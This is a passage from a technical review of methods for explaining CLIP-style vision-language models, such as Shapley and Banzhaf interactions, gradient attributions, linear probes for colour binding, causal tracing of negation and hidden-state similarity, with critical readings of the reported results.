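With only the word "cube" and the cube's region as parts, the two kinds of value are the same. The word adds 0.07 when the region is visible and 0.03 when it is hidden, so its value is the average, 0.05. The region adds 0.06 when the word is visible and 0.02 when it is hidden, so its value is 0.04. The word's and region's values add up to 0.09, which is the whole rise from 0.22 with both hidden to 0.31 with both visible.

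In *MM-SHAP* (2023), Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank used Shapley values to measure how much CLIP and other models depend on text and on images. They added up the sizes of the words' values and of the patches' values, and calculated each total as a share of the whole. In the example, the text's share would be 0.05/0.09, or 56%. The share can reveal that a model hardly uses the picture, but it doesn't show which region a word depends on. The 0.05 for "cube" would be the same if the word interacted with the sphere.

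### Pairwise interactions in FIxLIP

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the test with four scores to every pair of parts. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random combinations of patches and word fragments, records the scores, and fits a formula that predicts the score from the set M of visible parts:

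$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

The constant e<sub>0</sub> is the predicted score with everything hidden, e<sub>i</sub> is what part i adds on its own, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the extra amount parts i and j add when both are visible. In the example, e<sub>0</sub> is 0.22, the word adds 0.03, the region adds 0.02 and the pair adds 0.04, which gives 0.31. The formula also includes pairs of words and pairs of patches.

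With 49 patches and 10 word fragments, the formula has 1,771 unknown numbers, and there are about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to hide some of the parts. FIxLIP therefore samples combinations and chooses the numbers that make the squared prediction errors small. Each part stays visible with probability p, so the quantity that the method tries to minimise is

$$\sum_{M}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

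A typical sample shows about 30 of the 59 parts if p is 0.5 and about 41 if p is 0.7, where the pictures look more like ordinary photographs. Baniecki and colleagues found that p = 0.7 was better for choosing which parts to hide when less than half the input was missing, and p = 0.3 was better when more than half was missing. The interactions therefore describe how the score behaves around a chosen amount of hiding, so a tester should check that the conclusion doesn't depend on p.

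Baniecki and colleagues hid image patches by setting their rescaled pixel values to zero, which turns them a uniform greyish colour. An outsider who knows how the service resizes pictures can do nearly the same by editing the file. For captions, the researchers made the text network ignore the hidden fragments without changing the positions of the others. An outsider would have to delete words instead, which the researchers mention as an alternative.

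One of their examples shows why pairs are useful. In a photograph of a doll hanging between two parking meters, the strongest interaction for CLIP was between "doll" in the caption and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". A high score for this caption therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that CLIP had recognised the doll. A heat map for the whole caption might mark the patch as important, but it wouldn't show which word the patch matched.

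### Testing the explanations themselves

A fitted formula can be wrong, so Baniecki and colleagues checked it with insertion and deletion tests. A deletion test hides the supposedly most important parts first, which should make the score fall quickly. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals those parts first, which should make the score rise quickly. They measured the area between the two curves. For FIxLIP, the program looks for the best combination of parts at each size instead of using a fixed ranking, because a patch may matter only when a particular word is visible.

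On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP separated the curves better than the gradient methods tested. It also found parts whose removal raised the score, such as words that added little to the caption. However, the comparison favours FIxLIP because its formula is fitted to scores of partly hidden inputs, and the test hides inputs in the same way. The researchers also chose the pairs with the highest similarity scores, so the method might do worse on weaker matches.

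Their other check, a pointing game, joins four ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two grid. The caption names one to four of the objects, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. A positive interaction counts as correct if it connects a word to its own photograph, and a negative one if it connects a word to another photograph. The score is the total size of the correct interactions divided by the total size of all of them. Across 500 inputs for each number of objects, FIxLIP with p = 0.7 scored 0.83 with one object and 0.85 with four. Shapley values scored 0.70 and 0.37.

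The fall to 0.37 is mostly a result of how the test works. Shapley values give one map for the whole caption, so the same map is used for every word. If all its values are positive and the caption names all four objects, exactly a quarter of the total is correct. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the result of a random method, but this is only right for methods with positive values. If the signs were random, about half the total would be correct, whatever the number of objects, which is still far below FIxLIP's 0.85.

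The pointing game is good evidence that CLIP's score connects "banana" to the right photograph in the grid. But "plane" could interact with the sky around the plane, and the test would count this as correct because the sky is in the same photograph. Checking whether the score relies on the object itself requires covering the plane and the sky separately.

### How many scores this takes

Testing one word and one region takes four scores, while FIxLIP's main experiments used about 2.1 million for each pair of picture and caption. The two encoders work separately, so Baniecki and colleagues could encode the partly hidden pictures and partly hidden captions once each, then score every combination. For 49 patches and 10 word fragments, their rule gives about 7,100 versions of the picture and 300 of the caption.

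This shortcut works only if the tester can get the embedding vectors. A tester who can get only the similarity scores has to request all 2.1 million of them, which would take more than two days for one picture and its caption at ten scores a second.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller budgets, from 1,000 to 100,000 calls to CLIP. It compared FIxLIP's fitted formula with its own method, ProxySHAP, on 200 COCO pairs with about 60 to 72 parts each. With 60 parts, the formula has 1,831 unknown numbers, so 1,000 scores can't determine them all. ProxySHAP instead trains decision trees to predict the score based on which parts are visible, then calculates the trees' interactions exactly.

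ProxySHAP did better than FIxLIP's regression on the insertion and deletion tests for both versions of CLIP. An extra step to correct the trees' errors took about ten times as long without improving the result. At ten calls a second, the smallest budget takes under two minutes and the largest under three hours. An outside tester could therefore use this kind of method on a few dozen examples, but probably not on a whole benchmark.

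BiomedCLIP's text network splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into fragments such as "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding "dle" leaves "sad", which has nothing to do with the scan. Rymarski and colleagues used a grammar program to group fragments into words and words into phrases. Grouping also reduces the computation needed. For captions of over 30 words, it reduced the number of parts from more than 70 to fewer than 15. The researchers suggest that 50,000 samples may be too few without grouping.

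On captions of under ten words, grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given that results varied by about 0.4 between captions. On long captions, the ungrouped version did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues attribute this to the ungrouped version capturing scattered effects of background noise and adverbs. If the score does depend on these effects, a faithful explanation should include them. Grouping makes the result easier to read but may hide some of what the score depends on.

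### Methods that use gradients

A gradient measures how much the score would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. Calculating gradients requires access to the weights but avoids scoring thousands of edited inputs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same difference between four scores. Its covered picture is completely black, and its shortened caption contains only padding, the filler that brings captions to a fixed length.

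They then divide this difference among all pairs of image features i and text features j. For an image a and a caption b, with the black picture r<sub>a</sub> and the padding r<sub>b</sub>, the share of each pair is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

Here J<sup>a</sup><sub>ki</sub> is the average effect of image feature i on the kth number of the image embedding as the input changes gradually from black to the real picture. J<sup>b</sup><sub>kj</sub> is the equivalent for the text. Because neither encoder depends on the other's input, the program can calculate the two averages separately and multiply them. Adding up the A<sub>ij</sub> for the features of one word and one patch gives the interaction between that word and that patch.

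The shares add up to the difference between the four scores, apart from small numerical errors. Moeller and colleagues also treat this total as approximately the original pair's score, assuming that the black picture and the padding score about zero with everything. That assumption is doubtful for CLIP because even mismatched pairs usually score above zero, so it is safer to treat the shares as parts of the interaction.

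For objects named in COCO captions, the most strongly matched patch was inside the object's box 79.0% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP, and the median share of positive interaction inside the box was 72.3%. For an openly trained CLIP, these figures were 63.3% and 49.4%. They rose to 83.2% and 71.1% after further training on COCO captions with the ordinary contrastive loss and no boxes.

Results varied widely by object. In the openly trained model, an average of 92% of the positive interaction for sheep was inside the box, compared with 7% for snowboards. Some of this difference probably comes from size, since sheep usually fill more of a picture than snowboards do. A box covering 30% of a picture would contain 30% of the total even if the map were spread evenly. Dividing each share by the box's share of the picture would help show how much of the difference comes from size.

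Moeller and colleagues also checked whether a word interacts negatively with the wrong object. In photographs with two kinds of object, a word's interaction with its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and its interaction with the other object was negative in 65.6%. They conclude that CLIP actively penalises mismatches, but scaling embeddings to length one can also make these interactions negative.

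Suppose "cube" and "sphere" have perpendicular embeddings, and the embedding of a picture or caption containing both is their sum, scaled to length one. The full picture and full caption then score 1. The score drops to 0.707 if only the word "cube" is removed or only the sphere is covered, and to 0 if the word is removed and the sphere is covered. The interaction between "cube" and the sphere is therefore 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 0 = −0.414, although nothing in this model penalises mismatches. The interaction between "cube" and the cube is 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 1 = 0.586, because removing both leaves a caption and picture that contain only the sphere and score 1.

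In another test, Moeller and colleagues replaced the object in a caption with a wrong one. On captions generated from annotated scenes, the score fell in 89.1% of cases, but the interaction between the object's name and its box fell in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of cases, the model gave the wrong caption a lower score even though the match to the relevant region did not weaken. The method may have assigned some of the interaction to the wrong region, but the model may also be able to reject a wrong caption without relying on the region it should. On 100 COCO examples checked by hand, both figures were 95.2%.

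In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use gradients to weight features from inside the image network, which gives a heat map of the regions that matter for a whole caption. The same calculation on the text network shows which words matter. They prefer this method to hiding parts of the picture because hiding needs many calculations and its results depend on the size of the hidden parts and what replaces them.

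Zhao and colleagues also report that CLIP's matching shows "concept decomposition and addability", which roughly means that a phrase's match with an image is the sum of the matches for each part of the phrase. This agrees with Alshehri and colleagues' results for two-noun queries. If matches mostly add up, hiding one object at a time shows fairly well what the score depends on.

Baniecki and colleagues compared these methods on the pointing game for CLIP ViT-B/32.

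| Method | What it uses | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Scores of partly hidden inputs | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | Scores of partly hidden inputs | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Gradients | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues | Gradients | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Treating words and regions as pairs matters much more here than having access to the weights. An experiment that combined a heat map with word deletion supports this. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) hid different sets of words and measured how Grad-ECLIP's heat map changed. On ViT-B/16 with four objects, this raised Grad-ECLIP's result from 0.25 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 for FIxLIP and 0.86 for Moeller and colleagues' method.

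### Unfamiliar pictures and helpful backgrounds

CLIP's training pictures rarely have half their area painted grey, so a drop in the score may reflect how the network handles strange pictures rather than ordinary ones. A tester can compare grey paint, blur and repainted background, which make a picture strange in different ways. If all three give a similar interaction for the cube and almost none for an equal area of floor, strangeness is an unlikely explanation. It also helps to hide only a few parts at a time and to replace the object with another of the same size.

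The surroundings can cause the opposite problem by keeping a score high after the object is covered. If a photograph still scores high with "surfboard" when the board is covered, the sea may be enough on its own. The board may still affect the score, because its effect may overlap with the sea's. To check, the tester can cover the board alone, the sea alone, and then both. The interaction between two regions is calculated in the same way as the interaction between a word and a region. If the score is 0.30 with everything visible, 0.29 with either region covered and 0.20 with both covered, the interaction is 0.30 − 0.29 − 0.29 + 0.20 = −0.08, so either region largely makes up for the loss of the other.

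The failures that Moeller and colleagues examined suggest that this is common. They looked at about 200 cases for each of three models in which less than 20% of the positive interaction was inside the object's box. About half of the cases showed typical scenes, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together.

Printed text can also contribute to a score when the object is hard to recognise. When Rymarski and colleagues turned a scan of a liver upside down, its score fell from 0.459 to 0.306. Numbers printed on the scan contributed most to the remaining score.

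Even a clear interaction between a word and the right region is weak evidence of binding. A model that only records which colours are present would give "red" the same interaction with the cube's region in the true caption and in "a blue cube and a red sphere". A tester can check whether the interaction changes between the two captions. Baniecki and colleagues' formula includes only interactions between pairs, so it can't represent an effect that requires "red", "cube" and the cube's region together. They leave interactions among three or more parts to future work.

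Even a formula that predicted every score correctly couldn't distinguish networks that compute the same scores in different ways. Gradient methods do use the network's internals, but Moeller and colleagues warn against treating the results as guaranteed explanations. These methods usually trace the score back only to a late layer, where the network has already mixed information from different patches, so a feature at the cube's position may include information about the sphere or the floor.

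## Comparing the scores with what the model encodes and uses

When CLIP gives a true caption and its colour-swapped version the same score, either its embeddings don't encode which object has which colour or cosine similarity doesn't reflect it, and the tie doesn't show which. A tester with the embeddings can look for that information in them, and one with the weights can also change a step inside the network and check whether the score changes.

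### Reading colours from the embeddings

Koishigarina and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on computer-drawn scenes with two objects. Each CLEVR scene shows two of three shapes, each in one of eight colours. PUG:SPAR scenes show two animals. The left one is always blue or covered in grass and the right one is always red or made of stone, so a program could work out the colour from the position. The researchers therefore made PUG:SPARE, in which 12 animals appear in eight colours on either side.

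In the score test, CLIP chose between the true caption and the swapped one. In the other test, the researchers trained two linear probes for each object, one to predict its colour from the image embedding and one to predict it from the text embedding. They kept some combinations of two coloured objects for testing only. For example, "brown cube and blue sphere" might appear in training, and "brown cube and red cylinder" only in the test.

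| Scenes | Caption choice (chance 50%) | Probe on images | Probe on texts | Chance for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

The image and text embeddings can both encode which colour goes with which shape even when their cosine similarity doesn't depend on it. In an invented example with three coordinates, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the picture with the colours exchanged has (0.8, −0.6, 0). Their captions have the embeddings (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). A probe can read the pairing from the second coordinate of the image embeddings and the third coordinate of the text embeddings. But every picture scores 0.64 with every caption, because the two encoders record the pairing in different coordinates.

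The weights of the real probes fit this explanation. If the two encoders recorded colours in the same way, the image and text probes would have similar weights, but the cosine similarity between those weights was only 0.20 for CLEVR, 0.18 for PUG:SPAR and 0.09 for PUG:SPARE.

These probes need the embedding vectors but not CLIP's weights, and scores against enough varied texts could replace the image vectors.

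### How much of the probe's accuracy is binding

A probe can score well without relying much on what the model learned. To check for this, Koishigarina and colleagues gave CLIP's encoders new random weights and trained them only to list the colours in a scene, not which object had each one. Probes on these encoders still named an object's colour correctly 66% of the time from images and 85% from texts.

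Both figures should be compared with about 56%, rather than with the 12% chance level, which they far exceed. A probe could reach 56% even if the embedding recorded the two colours but not which object had which. In seven out of every eight CLEVR combinations, the objects have different colours, and the probe would be right half the time by picking one of the two. In the eighth, both objects have the same colour, so the probe would always be right. Its overall accuracy would be 7/8 × 50% + 1/8 × 100%, or about 56%.

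On a scale where 56% counts as no binding and 100% as perfect binding, CLIP's image embeddings score 91% and the colour-listing encoder's score 22%. For text embeddings, CLIP scores 100% and the colour-listing encoder scores 66%.

Koishigarina and colleagues say the control confirms that bag-of-words models lack the structure that binding needs. The image result supports this, since CLIP's training made the pairing much easier to read, but the text result does not. The colour-listing text encoder kept about two-thirds of the pairing information although its training never required any, probably because a text network receives the words in order and loses little of that order. A probe accuracy of 100% on CLIP's text embeddings is therefore weak evidence that CLIP learned to bind words in captions. The CLEVR test is also small, with 19 of the 192 combinations.

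The image result also holds in more crowded scenes, though less strongly. With up to ten objects, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. In another experiment, each picture showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained one red sphere. The red sphere shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres, so a list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without it. A linear classifier trained on 800 pictures detected it more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects. The model's accuracy was at chance when it chose between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't. But the two captions differ in length, and a model that always chose the longer one would also get 50%.

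### A linear map that recovers the pairing

If the encoders store the pairing in different places, a fixed change to the text embeddings might bring the two together. Koishigarina and colleagues multiply each text embedding t by a matrix A before computing the score, which becomes

$$v\cdot(At)$$

In the invented example, a matrix can move the third coordinate into the second. The true caption's embedding then becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the swapped caption's becomes (0.8, −0.6, 0), so the first picture scores 1 with the true caption and 0.28 with the swapped one.

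The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only the matrix A, starting from the identity matrix. They used the standard contrastive loss and added swapped captions to each batch. Accuracy at choosing the true caption rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The weights of the image and text probes also became much more similar, with cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.78.

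This is strong evidence that both embeddings already contained the information, because a matrix applied only to the text can't add anything about the picture. A preference for one wording can't explain the result either, since each swapped caption in these sets is the true caption of another scene. The repaired model is still a dual encoder with one vector per text, so it is evidence against the claim that such models can't bind, as is CLIP after training on ColorSwap.

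The results on photographs are harder to interpret. The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-B/32, for the linear map trained on COCO with and without shuffled captions, and for NegCLIP, which retrains the whole network.

| Test | CLIP | Map, with shuffled captions | Map, without them | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 69 | 64 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 82 | 59 | 81 |
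| ARO, word order (Flickr) | 60 | 84 | 42 | 91 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48 | 81 | 32 | 86 |
| SugarCrepe, add | 73 | 81 | 83 | 87 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 80 | 82 | 83 | 85 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 62 | 74 | 69 | 75 |
| COCO, right photograph first | 30 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

On ARO, the map's gains disappear when it is trained without shuffled captions, and it then does worse than CLIP on three of the four tests. Training with shuffled captions allows the same shortcut as in NegCLIP's training, which is to give shuffled text a low score with any picture. A matrix can do this if the embeddings of shuffled captions differ from those of normal ones in some consistent direction. The ARO results therefore add little to the evidence for binding.

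The map does at least as well on SugarCrepe's additions and replacements and on COCO search when it is trained without shuffled captions, so those gains seem to come from fitting CLIP to COCO's photographs and captions. Swaps are the fairest test of binding in the table. Training without shuffled captions produces 7 of the 12 points gained on swaps, and the other 5 might come from learning to bind. Training with shuffled captions on a web collection instead of COCO raised accuracy on swaps from 62% to 68%.

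The map also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, from 56% to 46% after training on COCO and to 51% after training on the web collection.

More seriously, the map may not extend to new pairs. Koishigarina and colleagues tested it on an older version of the two-object task that leaves some coloured objects, such as brown cubes, out of training. The map was right 1.29% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a fully retrained CLIP. Guessing among a handful of captions would do much better, so both models seem to have learned to favour pairs from the training data. When every pair appeared in training, the map's accuracy was 94.3%. The map can recover the colours of familiar objects from CLIP's embeddings, but it is not a general rule for attaching any colour to any object.

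### What an intervention adds

A probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In the last step of a dual encoder, a tester who has the vectors can check this directly by calculating exactly how much each part of them contributes to the dot product. The tester can't examine the earlier steps without the weights.

In an intervention, researchers change one intermediate result, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and compare the output with the original. Unlike a probe, an intervention can distinguish a unit that affects the score from a duplicate whose output the rest of the model doesn't use.

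Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, used causal tracing, a method developed for language models. They took their data from the part of VALSE in which two captions differ only by a "no". To give both captions the same length, they changed "There are giraffes" to "There are some giraffes". CLIP chose the right caption for about 69% of the pictures.

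This choice is easier than ranking photographs for the query "no giraffes". Both captions name giraffes, so the noun's contribution to the score largely cancels out, and a small effect of "no" can decide the result. A model can't succeed by always preferring the same wording, because the caption with "no" is correct about half the time.

Suppose a photograph of giraffes scores 26 with the "some" caption and 23 with the "no" caption, a gap of 3 points on the enlarged scale that CLIP uses for its percentages. In causal tracing, the program first processes the "no" caption and records the state of the text network at every word position in every layer. It then processes the "some" caption, but replaces the state at one position in one layer with the state recorded there. If the score falls from 26 to 23.6, the substitution has reproduced 2.4 of the 3 points, or 80% of the effect of "no".

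Quantmeyer and colleagues repeated this for every layer and position. The whole effect must come from the position of "no" at the start and from the last position at the end, because CLIP takes the text embedding from there, so the layers in between are more informative. When the "no" caption was the wrong one, almost all of the effect stayed at the position of "no" up to layer 3. In layer 4, it dropped sharply there and appeared at the last two positions. In the middle layers, no single position reproduced more than 60% of the effect, so the network seems to combine information from several positions. From layer 8 on, the effect was concentrated at the last position.

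The attention heads in layer 4 are consistent with this path. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from one position to another. Only 8% of the heads in the text network responded much more to "no" than to "some". The strongest of these was in layer 4 and copied information from the position of "no" to the second-to-last position. The pattern was similar in a separate set of 554 negated sentences.

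### Why tracing has not explained the failures

The same heads respond to "no" whether CLIP then picks the right caption or the wrong one. Among the heads that responded clearly, the strength of the response correlated only weakly with how well CLIP did (between -0.2 and 0.2). CLIP's text network registers the "no" in both cases, so attention to that word can't explain why CLIP fails on some pictures.

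The size of the object in the picture may also affect CLIP's accuracy. When the photograph showed the named object, CLIP did better if the object was large (a correlation of 0.32). Accuracy rose to 85% after Quantmeyer and colleagues excluded the 43% of these cases in which the object filled less than a tenth of the frame. However, they measured size with CLIPSeg, a program built on CLIP. CLIPSeg may underestimate the size of objects that CLIP recognises poorly, so poor recognition rather than small size could explain the lower accuracy.

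Causal tracing is poorly suited to studying failures because it divides by the gap between the two scores, so its result means little when the gap is close to zero. CLIP's gap was small for 295 of the 490 pictures. Quantmeyer and colleagues mapped the layers using the 153 pictures on which CLIP was clearly right. They describe the data as limited and say the method can't explain why the same processing succeeds in only some cases.

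Tracing inside the text network alone also can't show whether the model connects the words to the picture. That network never receives the image, so a substitution there can only change the caption's embedding from t to t*. The score changes by v·(t* − t), which may be the same for a picture with giraffes and a picture without. A tester has to repeat the substitution with both kinds of picture to show that the effect of "no" depends on what the picture contains. Since the two networks interact only through the dot product, evidence of internal use in a dual encoder has to combine tracing in one network with changes to the other network's input.

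### Later work on negation inside CLIP

Sammani and colleagues used a probe to test whether CLIP encodes negation, then tried to strengthen that encoding. They took 4,000 COCO captions and had a language model write a negated version of each. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones, using the text encoder's state at its final position. In three versions of CLIP, accuracy was 99% or higher by layer 4.

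The classifier can achieve that result just by detecting a word such as "no" or "without" in a caption, so the result doesn't show that the embeddings encode what the caption denies. CoN-CLIP is an extreme case because, according to Sammani and colleagues, it places all negated captions at nearly the same point, whatever they deny. A classifier could detect negation from such embeddings almost perfectly, but searches for "no dog" and "no car" would return much the same pictures.

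The second step was an intervention. The classifier's weights define a direction w, which the researchers scaled to length one. At each layer, they moved the state h towards it:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

The constant α controls the size of the push. They tested the intervention on 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, and searched 25,000 photographs. The judge model from their NegBench test, which checks that the scene is right and the denied object is absent, accepted the top photograph for 54.3% of queries, up from 44.9%. A version of CLIP trained further on 12 million negated examples reached 53.1% with the same judge, but two smaller judges scored it slightly higher than the intervention.

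Later layers therefore respond to a stronger negation signal. The experiment doesn't show that unmodified CLIP relies on this direction, because it strengthened the existing signal rather than removing it. Some of the gain could also come from finding the right scene more often.

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* instead removed each of the text network's 96 attention heads in turn, by setting its output to zero, and recorded how much the score for a negated prompt changed. A change shows that the head contributes to that score, but the head might contribute just as much without the negation. Removing the same head for the matching affirmative prompt would show whether it does. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) substituted internal states in several kinds of model and located the failures of contrastive encoders in the last steps, where the network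 pools its results and projects them into the shared space. This agrees with the linear map, which works on the output of those steps.

### Whether an encoder's failures carry over to written answers

Many models that write text receive pictures through an image encoder such as CLIP's, so they lose whatever the encoder loses. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues tested this with pairs of photographs that look clearly different to people but get nearly the same embedding from CLIP's image encoder. They asked text-writing models about the differences, using a benchmark they built from these pairs, called MMVP. The models often answered wrongly, and the researchers traced this partly to the encoder.

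Similar embeddings can still encode the difference between their inputs. Two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, which may be enough for a classifier to distinguish them. Models that generate text may also receive details that the single embedding lacks.

The complete model fails at the search for a red sphere even though its encoder has the information. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, did poorly on this kind of search in an earlier study by Declan Campbell and colleagues. The linear classifiers that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on the same encoder's embeddings usually succeeded, but they learned from 800 examples of the task, while LLaVA was given only a question. The comparison shows that the encoder isn't the cause of LLaVA's failure, but it doesn't show where in LLaVA the information goes unused.

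Recent models can still do badly on MMVP. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) reports scores between 48.0% and 50.0% for five models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The scores seem to be for single questions, where guessing gives 50%, because one of them, 49.7%, is possible with MMVP's 300 questions but not with its 150 pairs. Qwen2.5-VL has its own image encoder, so these results can't show whether CLIP's blind spots persist. Finding out whether the encoder or the language model causes the low scores requires a probe on the encoder's features for the same pictures.

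### Answers that survive the loss of the object

A text-generating model may also answer correctly without relying on the relevant part of the picture. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the vectors that carry the picture into the language model, and accuracy fell by only about 3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

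The models still use the picture, since their accuracy on POPE was only between 50% and 57% without any image. Lan and colleagues also point out that the image encoder has already mixed information between patches before the deletion, so the remaining tokens may still contain information about the whole scene.

Painting part of the photograph black avoids that problem, because the photograph is changed before it reaches the encoder. With 75% of the area black, seven models scored between 76% and 81%, compared with 94% to 98% for the full photographs. The drop is larger than it looks, because the right answer to half of POPE's questions is "no", and hiding part of a photograph can't make that answer wrong. A model that answered all of those questions correctly would score 78% overall if it said "yes" for only 56% of the objects that were there.

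Lan and colleagues then used only photographs that contained the object and removed it in three ways.

| Change to the photograph | Share of "yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|
| None | 93% to 99% |
| The object's exact outline painted black | 67% to 94% |
| A black rectangle over the object | 44% to 84% |
| The object replaced by an unrelated one | 27% to 63% |

They attribute the remaining "yes" answers mainly to the surroundings. The second row is weak evidence for this because the object's silhouette is still visible. The last row is the most convincing because the replacement leaves no silhouette. Even the best of the six models tested on those images reported the missing object in about a quarter of cases. The models' answers depend partly on the right region and partly on what usually appears in such a scene, much like CLIP's score for "surfboard" when the sea is in view.

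The probabilities behind the answers changed more than the answers did. Lan and colleagues measured log p(yes) − log p(no) for the first word of the answer. Covering the object usually lowered this margin but left it above zero, so the model still said "yes". A tester who has these probabilities can therefore detect reliance on a region that doesn't show in the written answers. Painting over the picture requires no special access, but computing the margin requires the model's word probabilities, and deleting image tokens requires running the model oneself.

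Lan and colleagues also found that image tokens from different parts of a picture become more alike in the encoder's deeper layers. They suggest that this makes the models less sensitive to local detail. This is plausible, but they did not vary how alike the tokens become to see whether the models' answers changed.

### Similarity between hidden states

In a vision-language model that generates text, images and words pass through the same layers. A tester can therefore use cosine similarity to directly compare their hidden states, the vectors inside those layers.

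Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested how early in a model such cosines carry meaning. They took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" in one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average state for 100 other words, which is a form of centring. Then they started from a grey image and used gradients to change it until its hidden states pointed in the same direction. If another model recognised the image as Jupiter, the text and image directions shared some meaning. GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons in images made from layer 1, although earlier studies had found such agreement only in later layers.

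GPT-5 received the category as a hint, so guessing among the four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Without hints, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues stress that a failure proves nothing, because the search for an image may have gone wrong. Even a success shows only that the information is there in comparable form, not that later layers use it.

*GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) uses cosines between hidden states to detect objects that a model invents when it describes a picture. The global score compares the state for the object's word with the state at the end of the instructions, which summarises the picture and the prompt. For the local score, the method uses the model's output layer to find the image patches most likely to produce that word, 32 out of 576 for LLaVA-1.5, and averages the cosines between the word and those patches. The final score is a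 weighted average of the two.

The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a real object scores higher than an invented one, for descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Attention to the image | 74.7% | 64.9% |
| Highest cosine with any patch | 75.4% | 63.2% |
| Park and Li's combined score | 83.7% | 72.6% |

The global score alone reached 79.3% on COCO and the local score 78.8%. The general fit between a word and a scene is therefore enough to separate most real objects from invented ones, without locating the object. The global score fails when an absent object would fit the scene. For example, an image of a birthday party got a high global score for "dining table" although there was no table. The local score avoided that error, but it can fail when something else looks like the object, such as a leather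 motorcycle seat that resembles a handbag.

The hidden states therefore contain evidence about whether an object is actually in the image that the word's probability doesn't reflect. A model of this kind computes the state at a word's position only after generating the word, so some of this evidence may have come too late to prevent the error, and the result doesn't show that the model failed to use evidence it already had. The method needs the hidden states and the output layer's weights, which aren't available for closed models.

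### Higher similarity without better use

Zhang and colleagues studied models that produce a few extra vectors, called latents, between receiving an image and writing the answer. Training pushes each latent towards the features of the image region relevant to the question. Researchers often treat the cosine similarity between latents and features as a sign of quality. Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of one model and compared this similarity with accuracy on V\*Bench, a test of finding small details in cluttered scenes.

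| Variant | Cosine | Accuracy | Change with latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 |
| Noise added in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 |
| Matching dropped midway | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 |
| Latents in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Latents in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 |

The correlation between cosine and accuracy across the five variants is −0.94, but nearly all of it comes from two variants, which train the latents in stages and have a high cosine and low accuracy. Among the other three, accuracy rises slightly with the cosine. A higher cosine can therefore accompany a worse model, but these results don't show that it generally does.

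The intervention is more informative, and it shows that the models hardly use the latents, however well these match the image. Setting the latents to zero, adding noise to them or replacing them with those from another question never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, which is eight of the 191 questions. Probes support this. They could predict the right answer from the state just before the model wrote it in 49% to 69% of cases, but from the latents in only 33% to 42%. Always guessing the most common answer letter would be right for 37% of the questions, so the latents held almost no usable information about the answer.

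This cosine compares a latent with image features rather than a picture with a caption, so the result is not direct evidence about CLIP's scores. But it is a clear example of a model passing a similarity test on a vector it barely uses.

### How the outcomes combine

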